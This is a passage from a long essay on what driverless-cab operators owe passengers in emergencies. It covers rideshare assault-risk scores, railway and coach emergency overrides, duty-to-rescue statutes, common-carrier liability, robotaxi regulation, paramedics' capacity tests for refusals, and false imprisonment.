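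The executive had a point, because a score of 0.81 does not mean an 81% chance of assault. GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026) gives Uber's own rate for the five most serious types of sexual assault as about 0.0001% of trips, or one in a million. Suppose the system flagged the riskiest 1% of rides and these included 15% of the assaults. Even with that impressive result, only about one flagged ride in 67,000 would end in such an assault. Riders would soon learn to ignore the warning, and many would be stranded late at night, wondering whether to get in.

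Uber could also have used the score to look for another driver, start an audio recording, or set RideCheck to react sooner on that trip. These steps are minor enough to be worth taking even when the alarm is nearly always wrong. In the New York Times investigation *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem*, Steel (2025) concluded from court records that Uber had tested tools that made rides safer and then set some aside to protect its business. Steel also found that Uber received a report of sexual assault or misconduct almost every eight minutes between 2017 and 2022. Uber answers that about three-quarters of the reports concern less serious matters, such as flirting or comments on appearance, and that most of them are unaudited.

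American juries have not settled whether a company must act on such a score. In the first trial, in 2025, jurors found Uber negligent over a passenger's safety but decided the negligence was not a substantial factor in the harm (Carrier Management, 2025). In Dean's case, in February 2026, the jury awarded $8.5 million because the driver was Uber's "apparent agent", meaning roughly that she could reasonably believe he was acting for the company. It did not find Uber negligent or its safety systems defective, and Uber said it would appeal (Fortune, 2026). A third jury, in North Carolina, awarded $5,000 in April to a woman whose driver had grabbed her thigh (Fortune, 2026). Uber then settled the next test case before trial (Consumer Notice, *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial*, 2026). Dean won because of what the driver did, so her verdict gives little guidance on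 what a company owes a passenger when its software has flagged a danger and the car has no driver.

### The train that does not stop

Railways have had passenger alarms for well over a century, and some of these alarms now override the passenger. On a traditional train, pulling the handle applied the brakes, and the train stopped wherever it was. If there is a fire on board, a tunnel may be the worst place to stop, because smoke collects there, rescuers are far away, and hundreds of people have to walk out in the dark.

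In November 1972, the crew of a Japanese night express found a fire in the dining car and stopped inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, nearly 14 kilometres long, as the rules then required. Thirty people died. Three years earlier, another crew had driven a burning train out of the same tunnel, and the railway had disciplined them for it. Crews made both decisions, but stopping in a tunnel is just as dangerous when a passenger pulls the emergency handle.

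The solution is an emergency brake override, which alerts the driver when a passenger pulls the alarm and lets the driver hold off the brakes until the train is out of the tunnel or at a station. Under the European Union's 2014 technical specification for passenger trains, a train standing at a platform or just leaving one brakes at once, since someone may be caught in a door. Elsewhere, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the train brakes by itself.

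This is among the mildest forms of paternalism. The passenger who pulls the handle wants to be safe and thinks stopping will achieve that, but the driver knows about the tunnel and the passenger probably does not. The railway refuses her instruction in order to keep her safe. A driverless cab does much the same when its passenger wants to stop in the fast lane and it carries on to the next exit. The railway's practice is a poor precedent for calling an ambulance for the man with chest pain, because he has said he wants to go home and is not mistaken about how to get there.

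The ten-second limit is a clever part of the design because it makes the override work only while somebody is awake to use it. A cab company could set a similar limit, so that if a passenger presses the button and no remote assistant answers in time, the car drives to the nearest safe stopping place and calls 911 itself. That would not have freed Lu in Wuhan, but it would help a passenger whose call was merely stuck in a queue.

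### The bus that a passenger can stop

On some Japanese buses the passenger overrules the driver. Japan's transport ministry published guidelines in 2016 for systems that stop a vehicle when its driver collapses, and in 2018 the manufacturer Hino put one in its Selega touring coach. The driver has an emergency button, and there are others above the front passenger seats. When a passenger presses one, lights and a chime warn everyone on board. The driver then has about three seconds to cancel before the coach slows to a halt, with its horn and hazard lights going. (Later systems can detect the collapse without anyone pressing anything.)

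The three-second pause lets a healthy driver cancel the stop if, for example, a curious child presses the button. If the driver is unconscious and cannot cancel, the coach stops. Passengers therefore don't have to diagnose a stroke before pressing the button.

Operators already follow something close to the same rule for silent passengers, which is to announce that help is coming, wait a little, and call 911 unless the passenger objects. But silence is much weaker evidence of an emergency in a cab passenger than in a coach driver. A driver who fails to react at 80 km/h is almost certainly in serious trouble, because drivers are supposed to be awake, while a passenger who fails to react at midnight is usually asleep. A cab company should therefore wait longer and try harder to wake passengers before it treats silence as consent to the call.

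### Passengers who never press

Even a well-designed button depends on the passenger deciding to use it, and people often put up with obvious warning signs. When Didi's Hitch service returned in late 2019, its app asked passengers to check that the car and driver matched the booking. In the trial period, 1,432 passengers cancelled after finding a mismatch, according to Huanqiu's *滴滴顺风车发布试运行期间安全透明度报告* (2020). Later complaints showed that passengers on another 643 trips had noticed a mismatch and got in anyway, less than two years after Zhao's murder on the same service had made national news. Those trips make up about three in ten of the known cases in which a passenger noticed a mismatch. The true share is probably higher, since passengers whose ride went well had little reason to complain.

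The same report shows that a safety feature is used much more when the passenger doesn't have to do anything in the moment. Audio recording covered 94% of Hitch trips, mostly because drivers turned it on, while passengers shared their trip with a friend or relative on only 7%. American evidence on cameras is also encouraging. GAO cites a 2013 study in which cities that required security cameras in taxis had a threefold reduction in murders of taxi drivers compared with cities that did not. A camera can deter a robber, but when a passenger falls ill it helps only if a person or software is monitoring it.

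Some passengers cannot press a panic button. Dean was, as her driver admitted, in no state to consent to anything, and a button on her phone would probably not have helped her. The man with chest pain could reach the button above his seat in a Zoox without getting up, but he won't press it because he doesn't want an ambulance. If he loses consciousness on the way home, he won't be able to change his mind.

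RideCheck is meant for passengers like these, since it checks on them without waiting for them to ask for help. But it uses the car's movements to decide when to check. When the driver is the threat, a strange detour or a long stop is a useful clue that the passenger is in trouble. Driverless software keeps to its route and the speed limit whatever is happening to the passenger, so someone could die during a trip that looks normal. To detect this kind of emergency, the operator would have to monitor the passenger directly.

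## Is anyone legally bound to rescue a passenger?

An operator that monitors its passengers will sometimes see one in danger. American courts have long required carriers, including cab companies, to help their passengers. In most of the United States, a stranger who saw the same danger could legally walk away, but a cab company has taken the passenger's money and put him in its car.

### The stranger who owes nothing

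Under the common law, the judge-made law the United States inherited from England, nobody has a general duty to help a person in danger, even when helping would be easy and safe. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why It's Hard to Punish Bad Samaritans* (2017) describes the death of Jamel Dunn, who drowned in a Florida pond while teenagers filmed and mocked him. Months later, the teenagers had faced no legal action because Florida did not require them to attempt a rescue or even call for help.

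Many people find this rule repugnant, but it has survived, partly because it is hard to say where a duty to help would end. The economist Walter Block asked whether someone who must throw a life raft to a drowning man must also feed a starving one. Scordato (2025), in *Empirical Instrumentalist Analysis*, still seeks to explain why American civil law imposes no duty to help.

Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* lists five exceptions to the rule: a person may have to help someone he has injured through carelessness, someone he has injured through no fault of his own, someone with whom he has a special relationship, someone he has undertaken to rescue, or anyone whom a statute protects. A cab company could fall under any of them. It may have injured the passenger if its car crashes, and it has arguably undertaken a rescue if its staff tell him that help is on the way. A rider who is told this,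 as some were in Wuhan, may decide not to call the police, and an American court could hold the company responsible if nobody comes.

### Where the law requires everyone to help

Germany, France and three American states impose a broad duty to rescue. The American laws are *Emergency medical care* (Vermont Statutes), *Good Samaritan Law* (Minnesota Statutes, 2025) and *Duty to assist* (Rhode Island General Laws). Germany's is section 323c of its criminal code, which juris publishes in English. France's is article 223-6 of its penal code, and a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, lists the penalties.

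| Where | When the duty begins | What counts as help | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | A person knows that someone is "exposed to grave physical harm" | "Reasonable assistance", unless others are already giving it | $100 fine |
| Minnesota | The same, but only for a person "at the scene of an emergency" | Reasonable assistance, which may mean trying to get police or medical help | A petty misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $300 |
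| Rhode Island | As in Minnesota | Reasonable assistance | Six months in jail, a $500 fine, or both |
| Germany | An accident, common danger or emergency makes help necessary, and the person can reasonably give it | The most effective help within the person's means | One year in prison or a fine |
| France | A person is in peril | Acting personally or summoning help | Five years in prison and a €75,000 fine |

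All five excuse a person who could help only by putting himself in danger, but a remote assistant is in no danger. Vermont and Germany also excuse someone who would have to neglect other important duties. An assistant overseeing several cars might try that defence, but it would rarely work, since calling an ambulance takes a minute or two.

The condition that someone be "at the scene" is a better defence. A remote assistant may be a thousand miles from the car, and on an ordinary reading of the Minnesota and Rhode Island statutes, a person watching through a camera is not at the scene. Minnesota's definition of "person" includes corporations, so a prosecutor could argue that the company is at the scene because its car is, but that argument seems strained. Vermont's duty has no such condition and depends only on what a person knows.

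Germany's duty is broader. Heinrich (2025) explains in *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB*, a worksheet on section 323c, that the duty falls on everybody and that, on the prevailing view, they must help immediately. Courts judge whether help was necessary from the viewpoint of a sensible observer at the time, regardless of whether the help would have worked.

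A court in Essen fined three bank customers in circumstances that any remote assistant would recognise. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* recounts that an 83-year-old man had fallen and lay unconscious beside the cash machines. Security cameras recorded four people walking past him, and about 20 minutes went by before a fifth called an ambulance. He died a week later. Three of the four told the court they had taken him for a homeless man asleep. They paid between €2,400 and €3,600 each, even though a medical report found that he would have died anyway. (The fourth had a medical excuse.)

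The remote staff who call 911 about motionless riders in Austin face the same uncertainty, though they are usually right when they think a rider is asleep. They can check by speaking through the cabin speakers, just as the bank customers could have bent down and spoken to the man. The Essen case doesn't mean that they must send an ambulance to everyone who dozes off. But an assistant who sees a slumped passenger and does nothing would be in a much worse legal position than one who wakes a passenger who was only asleep.

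A French case is closer still to the man with chest pain. Around midnight, a woman telephoned the doctor on call because her husband was vomiting. The doctor diagnosed a stomach infection over the phone and prescribed a drug. When she rang again at seven in the morning, he repeated the diagnosis, but her husband was having a heart attack. An appeal court gave the doctor a six-month suspended sentence, and the Cour de cassation (2009), France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld it. The doctor argued that he could not have ignored a danger he did not know about. The judges answered that, by failing to do what an on-call doctor should, he had deliberately left himself unable to assess the danger.

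The French judges relied heavily on the duties of doctors on call, and a support agent is not a doctor. Their reasoning is still a problem for a company that sets up an emergency line and trains its staff to ask no questions. Another paragraph of article 223-6, at issue in a Cour de cassation (2013) case about the ill-treatment of patients, punishes anyone who chooses not to prevent a violent crime when they could do so safely by acting at once. In France, staff watching an attack like the one on Sherman Watson might therefore have a duty to call the police, though not to drive through the attackers.

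None of the three American duties mentions a victim who refuses help, but Vermont has dealt with one such case separately. Under the Vermont Statutes' *No duty to aid* (2024), a terminally ill patient who takes a lethal dose of medication does not count as exposed to grave physical harm, so the people at the bedside need not intervene. The legislature presumably thought those people might have had to intervene without this exception.

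### Do such laws make people help?

To study how often Americans fail to rescue each other, law professor David Hyman collected media and other reports of refusals for "Rescue Without Law" (2006). He compared them with records from the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards for rescues. The University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows* gives his annual averages as 1.7 refusals, 263 rescues in which people risked their own safety, and 1,003 safer rescues, such as giving first aid. There were about 740 rescues for every refusal, and about 100 people a year died trying to save someone else.

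Hyman admitted to Pew Charitable Trusts that these counts can undercount refusals, because rescuers get medals while people who do nothing usually keep quiet about it. But he also missed all the rescuers who never got an award, and even if there were a hundred times as many refusals as he counted, his recorded rescues would still outnumber them by about seven to one. So he is probably right that most people help when they can.

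It is much harder to tell whether the statutes make any difference. *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, Hyman's piece for The Volokh Conspiracy, lists comparing states with and without a duty among his study's aims. But Vermont, Minnesota and Rhode Island together have only about 2% of the American population. At the national rate of 1.7 known refusals a year, they would produce roughly one every 25 years, so nobody would notice if a statute halved the number. Bystanders also have little reason to fear the penalties. Christopher Roberts, a law professor in Minnesota, told Pew Charitable Trusts that people are rarely, if ever, prosecuted or sued under these laws.

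The laws could even do some harm. Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, argues that bystanders do not divide neatly into good and bad, and that a law that pushes some to act may discourage others from cooperating. A witness who froze at first might come forward the next day, but she has a reason to stay silent if her failure to act was a crime. An operator that reacted too slowly would have a similar reason to withhold the cabin video.

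Hyman's findings are about people who see someone drowning or choking and act on instinct, so they are less reassuring about companies. Didi's phone staff were presumably as kind as anyone, but they had no authority to act on a friend's warning. A law may well change a call-centre script that lawyers spend months writing, even though it is unlikely to change what a bystander does when she has ten seconds to decide.

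### A carrier is not a stranger

The most important rule for an American cab company is in section 314A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement summarizes the law on civil wrongs. Courts often follow it, though it is not law, because it is written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 314A, a common carrier must take reasonable action to protect its passengers against unreasonable risk of physical harm. It must also give them first aid once it "knows or has reason to know" that they are ill or injured, and look after them until someone else can.

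According to the institute's commentary, a carrier will seldom have to do more than give what first aid it can and pass the sick person to a doctor, or to people who will get him one. A driverless cab cannot physically examine a passenger, so its operator's duty probably means talking to the passenger, calling 911, bringing the car to a place the ambulance can reach, and staying on the line. The law of refusal determines whether reasonable aid can include an ambulance the passenger has refused.

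The duty lasts only while he is a passenger, and this creates a bad incentive. If the man with chest pain gets home and collapses in his hallway, the company can argue that its responsibility ended when he shut the car door. An operator worried only about being sued might therefore be tempted to drive him home quickly, as he asks. The company's argument would be weak if its staff already knew about the pain, because the duty to aid him had begun in the car and they had done nothing.

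A driverless cab operator seems likely to count as a common carrier, which usually means a business that offers to carry any member of the public who will pay. Uber has long argued that it only connects riders with independent drivers, but Waymo can hardly make that argument because it carries passengers in its own driverless cars. Waymo limits its service to certain areas and can ban people who misbehave, but a bus company can do the same. The absence of a driver doesn't seem to matter much either. In 2005, the California Supreme Court held that the operator of a Disneyland ride with driverless vehicles could be a carrier of persons for reward, a status that brings a strict duty of care in California.

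A court would probably treat Waymo as a carrier, although no American appeals court appears to have decided the point. The question is harder when several companies share the work. Waymo began offering rides through Uber's app in Austin in 2025. If a passenger died in one of those cars, each company could argue that the other was the carrier, so the passenger's family would be sensible to sue both.

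### Does watching more mean owing more?

Under section 314A, a carrier has no duty to aid a passenger until it knows, or has reason to know, that something is wrong. Waymo would owe the man with chest pain aid if he called support and described the pain, but not if he only muttered to himself with the car's microphones off, because the company wouldn't know. Cases between these two are harder to decide.

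In the Restatement, a company has "reason to know" something if it already has information from which a sensible person would infer it. "Should know" is broader, and can include facts the company would have found if it had looked. A video of an unconscious passenger that no human has watched is a borderline case, since the company has the information but nobody has drawn the inference. If software has flagged the passenger as unresponsive and put an alert on somebody's screen, the company would find it very hard to deny that it had reason to know.

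So more monitoring does create more duty, but monitoring as little as possible would be bad for passengers and may not protect the company either. A carrier must also take reasonable action against unreasonable risks, which can include finding out about them. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, which would have brought them weather warnings. Few tugs had radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that the courts must decide what care requires.

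A cab company that already has a camera on every seat would have a weaker defense than those tug owners, at least after software becomes able to reliably tell a sick passenger from a sleeping one. The company could say it doesn't monitor passengers because it respects their privacy. That is a better reason than the cost of a radio, and a court would have to take it seriously. But an alert triggered by a slumped passenger intrudes on his privacy much less than staff watching him for the whole ride.

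Recordings also remove the main obstacle to enforcing a duty to rescue. Ken Levy, a law professor who supports these statutes, told Pew Charitable Trusts that it is hard to prove that a bystander knew about an emergency. With a driverless cab, the recorded call would often prove it.

### The company, the employee or the machine?

The car cannot bear the duty, because software has no money to pay damages, cannot be imprisoned, and is not a "person" under the American statutes. An American court would look to the operator, which is liable for what its employees do at work and for its own choices about the service. The operator is liable if a remote assistant hears a man describe crushing chest pain and hangs up, if it has too few assistants, or if it builds a cab with no means of calling for help.

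In Germany, a company cannot commit a crime, so section 323c applies to the individual employee who sees the passenger and does nothing. French courts can convict companies as well as people. Holding only the employee liable seems harsh when she is low-paid and following a script her managers wrote. It also gives her a strong reason to call an ambulance in any doubtful case, whatever the passenger wants, and gives the managers less reason to improve the script.

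A newer problem is whether Waymo legally knows that the man's chest hurts if he tells Gemini, the voice assistant in some Waymos, and no human hears him. Courts generally treat what an employee learns at work as known to the company, but a chatbot is not an employee. In a related Canadian case decided in 2024, Air Canada's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held Air Canada liable for everything on its website. The case settles little, because it was a small claim about what a chatbot told a customer rather than what a customer told a chatbot. But a company that puts a talking assistant in front of passengers will struggle to convince a jury that it did not know what they said.

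### Good Samaritan laws do not cover the paid helper

Good Samaritan laws protect people who help in an emergency from being sued if they make an honest mistake. They are meant for volunteers, not a cab company's staff. Vermont denies the protection to a helper who "will receive or expects to receive remuneration". Minnesota's protection does not cover someone who gives emergency care in the course of regular employment and expects payment for it.

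An operator could argue that the passenger paid for a ride, not medical care, and that it pays its support agents to answer questions about lost phones. This argument has some merit, particularly under Minnesota's wording, which refers to compensation "for rendering the care". But Waymo told its regulator that Rider Support agents help with medical events, so that help is part of their job.

The operator probably doesn't need the immunity much. The man with chest pain might complain about an unwanted ambulance bill, or about a car that stopped when he wanted to go home. If he dies because nobody called, his family could sue for millions. The risk of such a lawsuit gives an operator far more reason to call 911 than Vermont's $100 fine does, and the burden of false alarms falls mostly on passengers and ambulance crews.

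### What the rules for driverless vehicles add

The special rules for driverless vehicles mostly deal with crashes, breakdowns and blocked roads, rather than sick passengers. Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan. Under the state law behind the rules, the plan explains to police, firefighters and medics how to deal with the vehicle, such as how to reach the company's staff and move the car off the road. That would help an ambulance crew once it arrived, but the plan doesn't cover when the company should call an ambulance.

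Germany's road traffic act comes closer. Since 2021 it has required a human "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive themselves with no one on board in charge. If the vehicle puts itself into its safest available state, usually by stopping, the supervisor must immediately contact the people inside and take whatever steps road safety requires. Lu, the rider stranded on Wuhan's ring road, would have had a clear legal complaint under such a rule, but Baidu would still have needed more staff to answer him.

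Japan's rules, in force since 2023, are more specific about injuries. After an accident, the person supervising a driverless service remotely must alert the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, and send someone to the scene. The operator therefore needs staff close enough to reach the car.

The German and Japanese duties begin when something happens to the vehicle. A passenger's heart attack in a car that is driving normally would trigger neither, although in Germany section 323c would still apply to a supervisor who noticed it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is broader. It provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge, and leaves most of the detail to regulations. A passenger's chest pain is surely such a problem, and ministers could use the regulations to say so and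 to set how quickly a human must respond.

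## When may a rescuer act against a person's refusal?

The law of rescue mostly assumes that the person in danger wants to be rescued, but the man with chest pain says he doesn't. Philosophers, paramedics and judges have long dealt with such refusals, and most of them start by asking whether the person understands what he is refusing.

### The man on the bridge

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the standard example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he "does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, only he can judge whether crossing is worth it, so others should warn him but not stop him. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think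 properly.

By Mill's rule, the passenger should get a warning and then a ride home. His chest pain makes serious harm possible but not certain, and a remote assistant on an open line has time to warn him. Mill's last exception, for people too agitated to think clearly, is harder to apply because a frightened man in pain may be in that state.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built on Mill's exceptions in the 1980s. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought the law could protect people from harming themselves only when their conduct was less than "substantially voluntary", a view known as soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of the man at the bridge speaking only Japanese, so that nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist may hold him back by force, but only to find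 out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go, though a hard paternalist would sometimes continue to restrain him.

In the cab, soft paternalism would allow the assistant to open the line, question the man, and perhaps pull over for two minutes while he answers. Hard paternalism would allow an ambulance even after he had answered well, on the grounds that ten minutes with a paramedic is a small burden and a missed heart attack could kill him. But much the same is true of making a smoker see a doctor, so an operator that accepted this argument would have a reason to overrule almost any refusal.

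The passenger's reasons for refusing also matter. The encyclopedia separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A fairly modest form of paternalism allows others to restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float down, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A passenger who says "it can't be my heart, my arm doesn't hurt" has a fact wrong, and the assistant can correct him. A passenger of 84 who says he has had two heart operations and won't have a third may not be mistaken about any facts. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, argue that an AI system assists people only if it helps them advance the plans that matter to them. Sending an ambulance for the second passenger wouldn't do that, even if the operator meant well.

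### Four tests of capacity

Ambulance crews face a more practical version of Feinberg's question when they judge whether a patient has capacity. The law in many Western countries presumes that adults do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, and someone can have capacity for one decision but not for another. The entry describes it as a serious moral failure either to abandon a patient who needs protection by wrongly finding capacity, or to take away his power to run his own life by wrongly denying it.

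*High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four usual tests of capacity with sample questions. The answers below are ones the man might give if he has capacity.

| Test | What the paramedic asks | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | What is wrong with you, and what are we offering? | "It might be my heart. You want to take me to hospital." |
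| Appreciate | What could happen to you if you say no? | "I could die tonight." |
| Reason | Why don't you want to go? | "I've had this pain five times, and each time it was acid reflux." |
| Express a choice | What would you like to do? | "Go home", and the same again five minutes later |

Understanding a warning is easy to confuse with appreciating it, which means believing that it applies to you. A man who can repeat that chest pain can mean a heart attack, but privately believes that it could never happen to him, understands the warning without appreciating it. The reasoning test requires only that he reach his decision by thinking about his situation, even if the decision is unwise.

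McNeilly and colleagues estimate that patients decline treatment or transport after 5% to 10% of emergency calls. The University of Arizona's *Patient Refusal of Treatment or Transport* (2026) says that patients with capacity may refuse any part of their assessment, treatment or transport. If a man with chest pain refuses help, a careful crew will try to examine him, explain what might happen, try to change his mind, and perhaps put a doctor on the phone. If he shows he has capacity and still refuses, they record the conversation, tell him he can call again at any time, and leave.

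If the patient can't make the decision for himself, the crew looks for a written directive or someone entitled to decide for him, and otherwise takes him to hospital. Having drunk alcohol doesn't by itself show that he can't decide, because a heavy drinker may reason quite well with a lot of alcohol in his blood. When doubt remains after the crew has consulted a doctor, McNeilly and colleagues advise doing what seems best for the patient and writing down why. They say that courts tend to side with crews who act in good faith, but warn that courts can judge transporting a capable patient against his will as harshly as missing a critical illness.

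Some rules make it too easy to find that a patient lacks capacity. *Patient Initiated Refusal*, a MIEMSS protocol for ambulance crews in Maryland, lists as one warning sign judgement so impaired by severe illness that "a reasonable and medically capable person would seek further medical care". This test is nearly circular. If reasonable people accept help for chest pain, the man's refusal becomes evidence that he isn't fit to refuse, and only patients who agree with the crew can be sure of being found capable.

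### Which tests work through a loudspeaker?

All four tests are conversations, so a remote assistant could in principle run them. Doctors already do something similar by phone or radio when a patient refuses to go with an ambulance crew. For *Critical Steps for Determining Capacity to Refuse Emergency Medical Services Transport*, Carrillo, Ignell and colleagues (2024) surveyed 19 American doctors on how this should be done. They ran two rounds, with a video meeting in between, and kept the 16 steps that at least 80% of the doctors endorsed. Most of these steps could be done in a cab, such as asking the man why he is refusing, checking that his reasoning is consistent, explaining the risks, and considering whether drink or drugs are affecting him.

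But all 19 doctors endorsed the first step on the list, which is to get the patient's history and vital signs from the paramedic. The remote assistant has no paramedic in the car. Slurred speech might come from a stroke, alcohol or a bad microphone, and the assistant can't measure the man's pulse, blood pressure or blood sugar to find out which. Even with a paramedic present, only three of the doctors would recommend leaving a patient behind simply because he was alert and oriented, had normal blood sugar and still refused. Carrillo and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found low agreement about capacity among 28 emergency doctors and 139 ambulance staff.

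The ability to express a choice is the easiest to test remotely, because the assistant can ask twice and compare the answers. Testing understanding and reasoning should mostly work too, if the man can hear and speaks the same language. Appreciation is the hardest to test. A man who says "Yes, yes, I could die" may have thought about it or may just want to end the call, and a paramedic watching his face has a better chance of telling which. It is therefore easier over a loudspeaker to show that someone lacks capacity than to prove that he has it. If he can't say where he is going, he has clearly failed, but even if he answers everything well, he may still be getting worse in ways that nobody can hear.

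An operator could improve on this by putting a nurse or doctor on the line. *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls*, by Rai, Tennyson and Marshall (2020), covers a year of ambulance crews' calls to doctors, and refusals were the most common reason for calling. Rai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which patients who had refused were more likely to agree to go after a doctor spoke to them.

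Asking about money is also worthwhile. In the survey by Carrillo and colleagues, 15 of the 19 doctors wanted to suggest other kinds of care to patients who mentioned cost or other social concerns, one vote short of the threshold. A cab can offer to take the man to hospital for the price of a taxi ride. This is worse than an ambulance, because the cab has no defibrillator and nobody to use one, but it is much better than going home with a heart attack.

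### When he stops answering

If the man passes out, he loses capacity, and crews usually rely on implied consent, the assumption that an unconscious person would want help. Before crews can do this, Shared Health's *Treatment and Transport Refusal*, the rule for ambulance crews in Manitoba, Canada, requires that the situation be urgent, that treatment be needed to save life, limb or a vital function, that the patient be unable to consent, and that there be no substitute decision-maker at hand and no directive stating what he wants.

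The case is less clear if the passenger first said "don't call anyone". McNeilly and colleagues discuss a close parallel in which a crew revives a patient from an opioid overdose. If he has capacity when he wakes, he may refuse further help, even though the drug that revived him may soon wear off. If he then loses capacity again in front of the crew, they may assume his consent and resume treatment. On this view, a refusal no longer applies once the patient loses the capacity to make it.

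German courts once held a similar view about suicide and then largely abandoned it. In the Wittig case, a family doctor found a 76-year-old widow unconscious from an overdose, with a note asking him not to send her to hospital. He thought she could survive only with severe permanent damage, if at all, and stayed with her until she died. In 1984 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let his acquittal stand, but only because his decision was defensible in such an extreme situation. The judges said that, in principle, control passes to the doctor once a suicidal patient loses consciousness, and he must then try to save her. Helping with a suicide was not a crime, so a doctor could lawfully help a patient to die but had to rescue her once she passed out.

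In July 2019 the same court upheld the acquittals of two doctors who had honoured such wishes. One had stayed with two women, aged 81 and 85, while they died from drugs they had taken. The other had supplied drugs to a 44-year-old with a painful chronic illness and visited her while she lay unconscious. The court held that the women had chosen freely, so the doctors had no special duty to save them, and that Germany's general duty to rescue did not require help against their known will. But the choice has to be free, and in 2024 German courts sentenced both doctors to three years in prison over later suicides, finding that mental illness had prevented the patients from deciding freely.

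The 2019 rulings would help a remote assistant very little. The women expected to lose consciousness and die, so passing out was part of what they had chosen. The man in the cab refused an ambulance because he thought he had heartburn and wanted to be at home. His collapse is strong evidence that he was wrong, so the assistant should call 911. The decision is harder if a passenger says, "I know it's my heart, and I want to die in my own bed." His wish clearly still applies after he passes out, but the assistant has known him for four minutes and can't tell whether he has thought about it for years or is severely depressed.

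### What police need before they go in

Suppose the cab gets him home, he goes inside, and support calls the police because he isn't answering his phone. The police need grounds to enter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026) concerned William Case, who told his ex-girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a click, then a pop, then nothing. Officers saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note through the windows of his house, and got no answer when they shouted. They went in after about 40 minutes. Case burst out of a closet holding something that looked like a gun, and an officer shot him in the abdomen. He recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting a police officer.

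Case argued that the officers had needed "probable cause", the standard for criminal searches. The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that officers need no warrant to go into someone's house when the facts give them an "objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that a person inside is badly hurt or soon will be. This standard requires more than the reasonable suspicion needed to stop someone on the street, and it allows officers to deal with the emergency but not to search the house.

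The constitutional rule binds the police, not the cab company, but the company's call may supply most of what the police know. "He described crushing chest pain, went in ten minutes ago and has stopped answering" might well be enough to justify entry, while "A passenger seemed unwell" almost certainly isn't. A remote assistant who exaggerates to get a quicker response could therefore lead armed officers to enter without good reason.

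Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that police can make a mental-health crisis worse. She cited research that people with serious mental illness are seven times more likely than others to be killed in encounters with police. She suggested that officers might first try talking from a distance or by phone, or contacting family and friends. A remote assistant can do much of this before anyone sends a patrol car. For chest pain, the assistant should ask for medics rather than police.

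Justice Gorsuch traced the rule to an old privilege of private citizens, who may enter someone's property if it seems necessary to prevent serious harm. The privilege ends if the rescuer knows, or has reason to know, that the person doesn't want help. Oddly, Gorsuch didn't discuss how this limit applied to Case, who had threatened to shoot any police who came. None of the justices considered whether Case was in a fit state to refuse. Perhaps they took for granted what McNeilly and colleagues call an "emergency exception", under which a suicidal person's refusal doesn't stop rescuers even if he appears to have capacity. A man who refuses an ambulance for suspected heartburn isn't suicidal, so the ordinary limit is more relevant to him.

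### Calling for help and holding someone

A remote assistant who calls 911 against the man's wishes intrudes less than someone who enters his house. The man loses some privacy and perhaps some money, but he can still tell the crew to go away. Under Manitoba's explicit rule, nobody should infer consent to treatment from a 911 call. The call brings a trained person who can run the four tests properly, which makes it much easier to justify than forced treatment. It is fairly close to what a soft paternalist may do at the bridge.

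Keeping a passenger in the car against his will could be false imprisonment. In American law, a person commits false imprisonment by deliberately confining someone within fixed limits without consent or legal authority, if the victim knows about it or is harmed by it. A few minutes can be enough. But blocking one route isn't confinement if another is open. In an English case of 1845, organisers had closed off part of a London bridge to seat spectators at a boat race, and a man who climbed in was stopped from going forward. The court held that he had not been imprisoned, because he could still turn back.

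A cab that pulls over, lets its passenger open the doors and waits for an ambulance probably doesn't imprison him. Locking him in until medics arrive would probably be false imprisonment if he has mental capacity and wants to leave. Driving him to a hospital after he has objected might be too, because he agreed to a ride home and can't get out at 40 mph. Courts have treated a driver's refusal to stop and let a passenger out as false imprisonment, though a short delay to find a safe place to stop should be fine.

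If the person lacks capacity, necessity can justify some restraint, but judges have been stricter about confining people than about entering houses. Gorsuch mentions a 1772 case in which somebody had confined a person in a madhouse for two months. The judge, Lord Mansfield, said any defence of necessity would have to meet "the strictest test". Gorsuch thought it natural for the law to require a far stronger justification for a serious loss of liberty than for entering a house to save a life.

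An operator can avoid most of this trouble by continuing to drive the man home and sending the ambulance there. He gets the ride he paid for and can refuse treatment at home. This would be a bad plan if he lived 40 minutes away and the hospital were nearby, but on a short ride it may add little or no delay.

### Ulysses in the back seat

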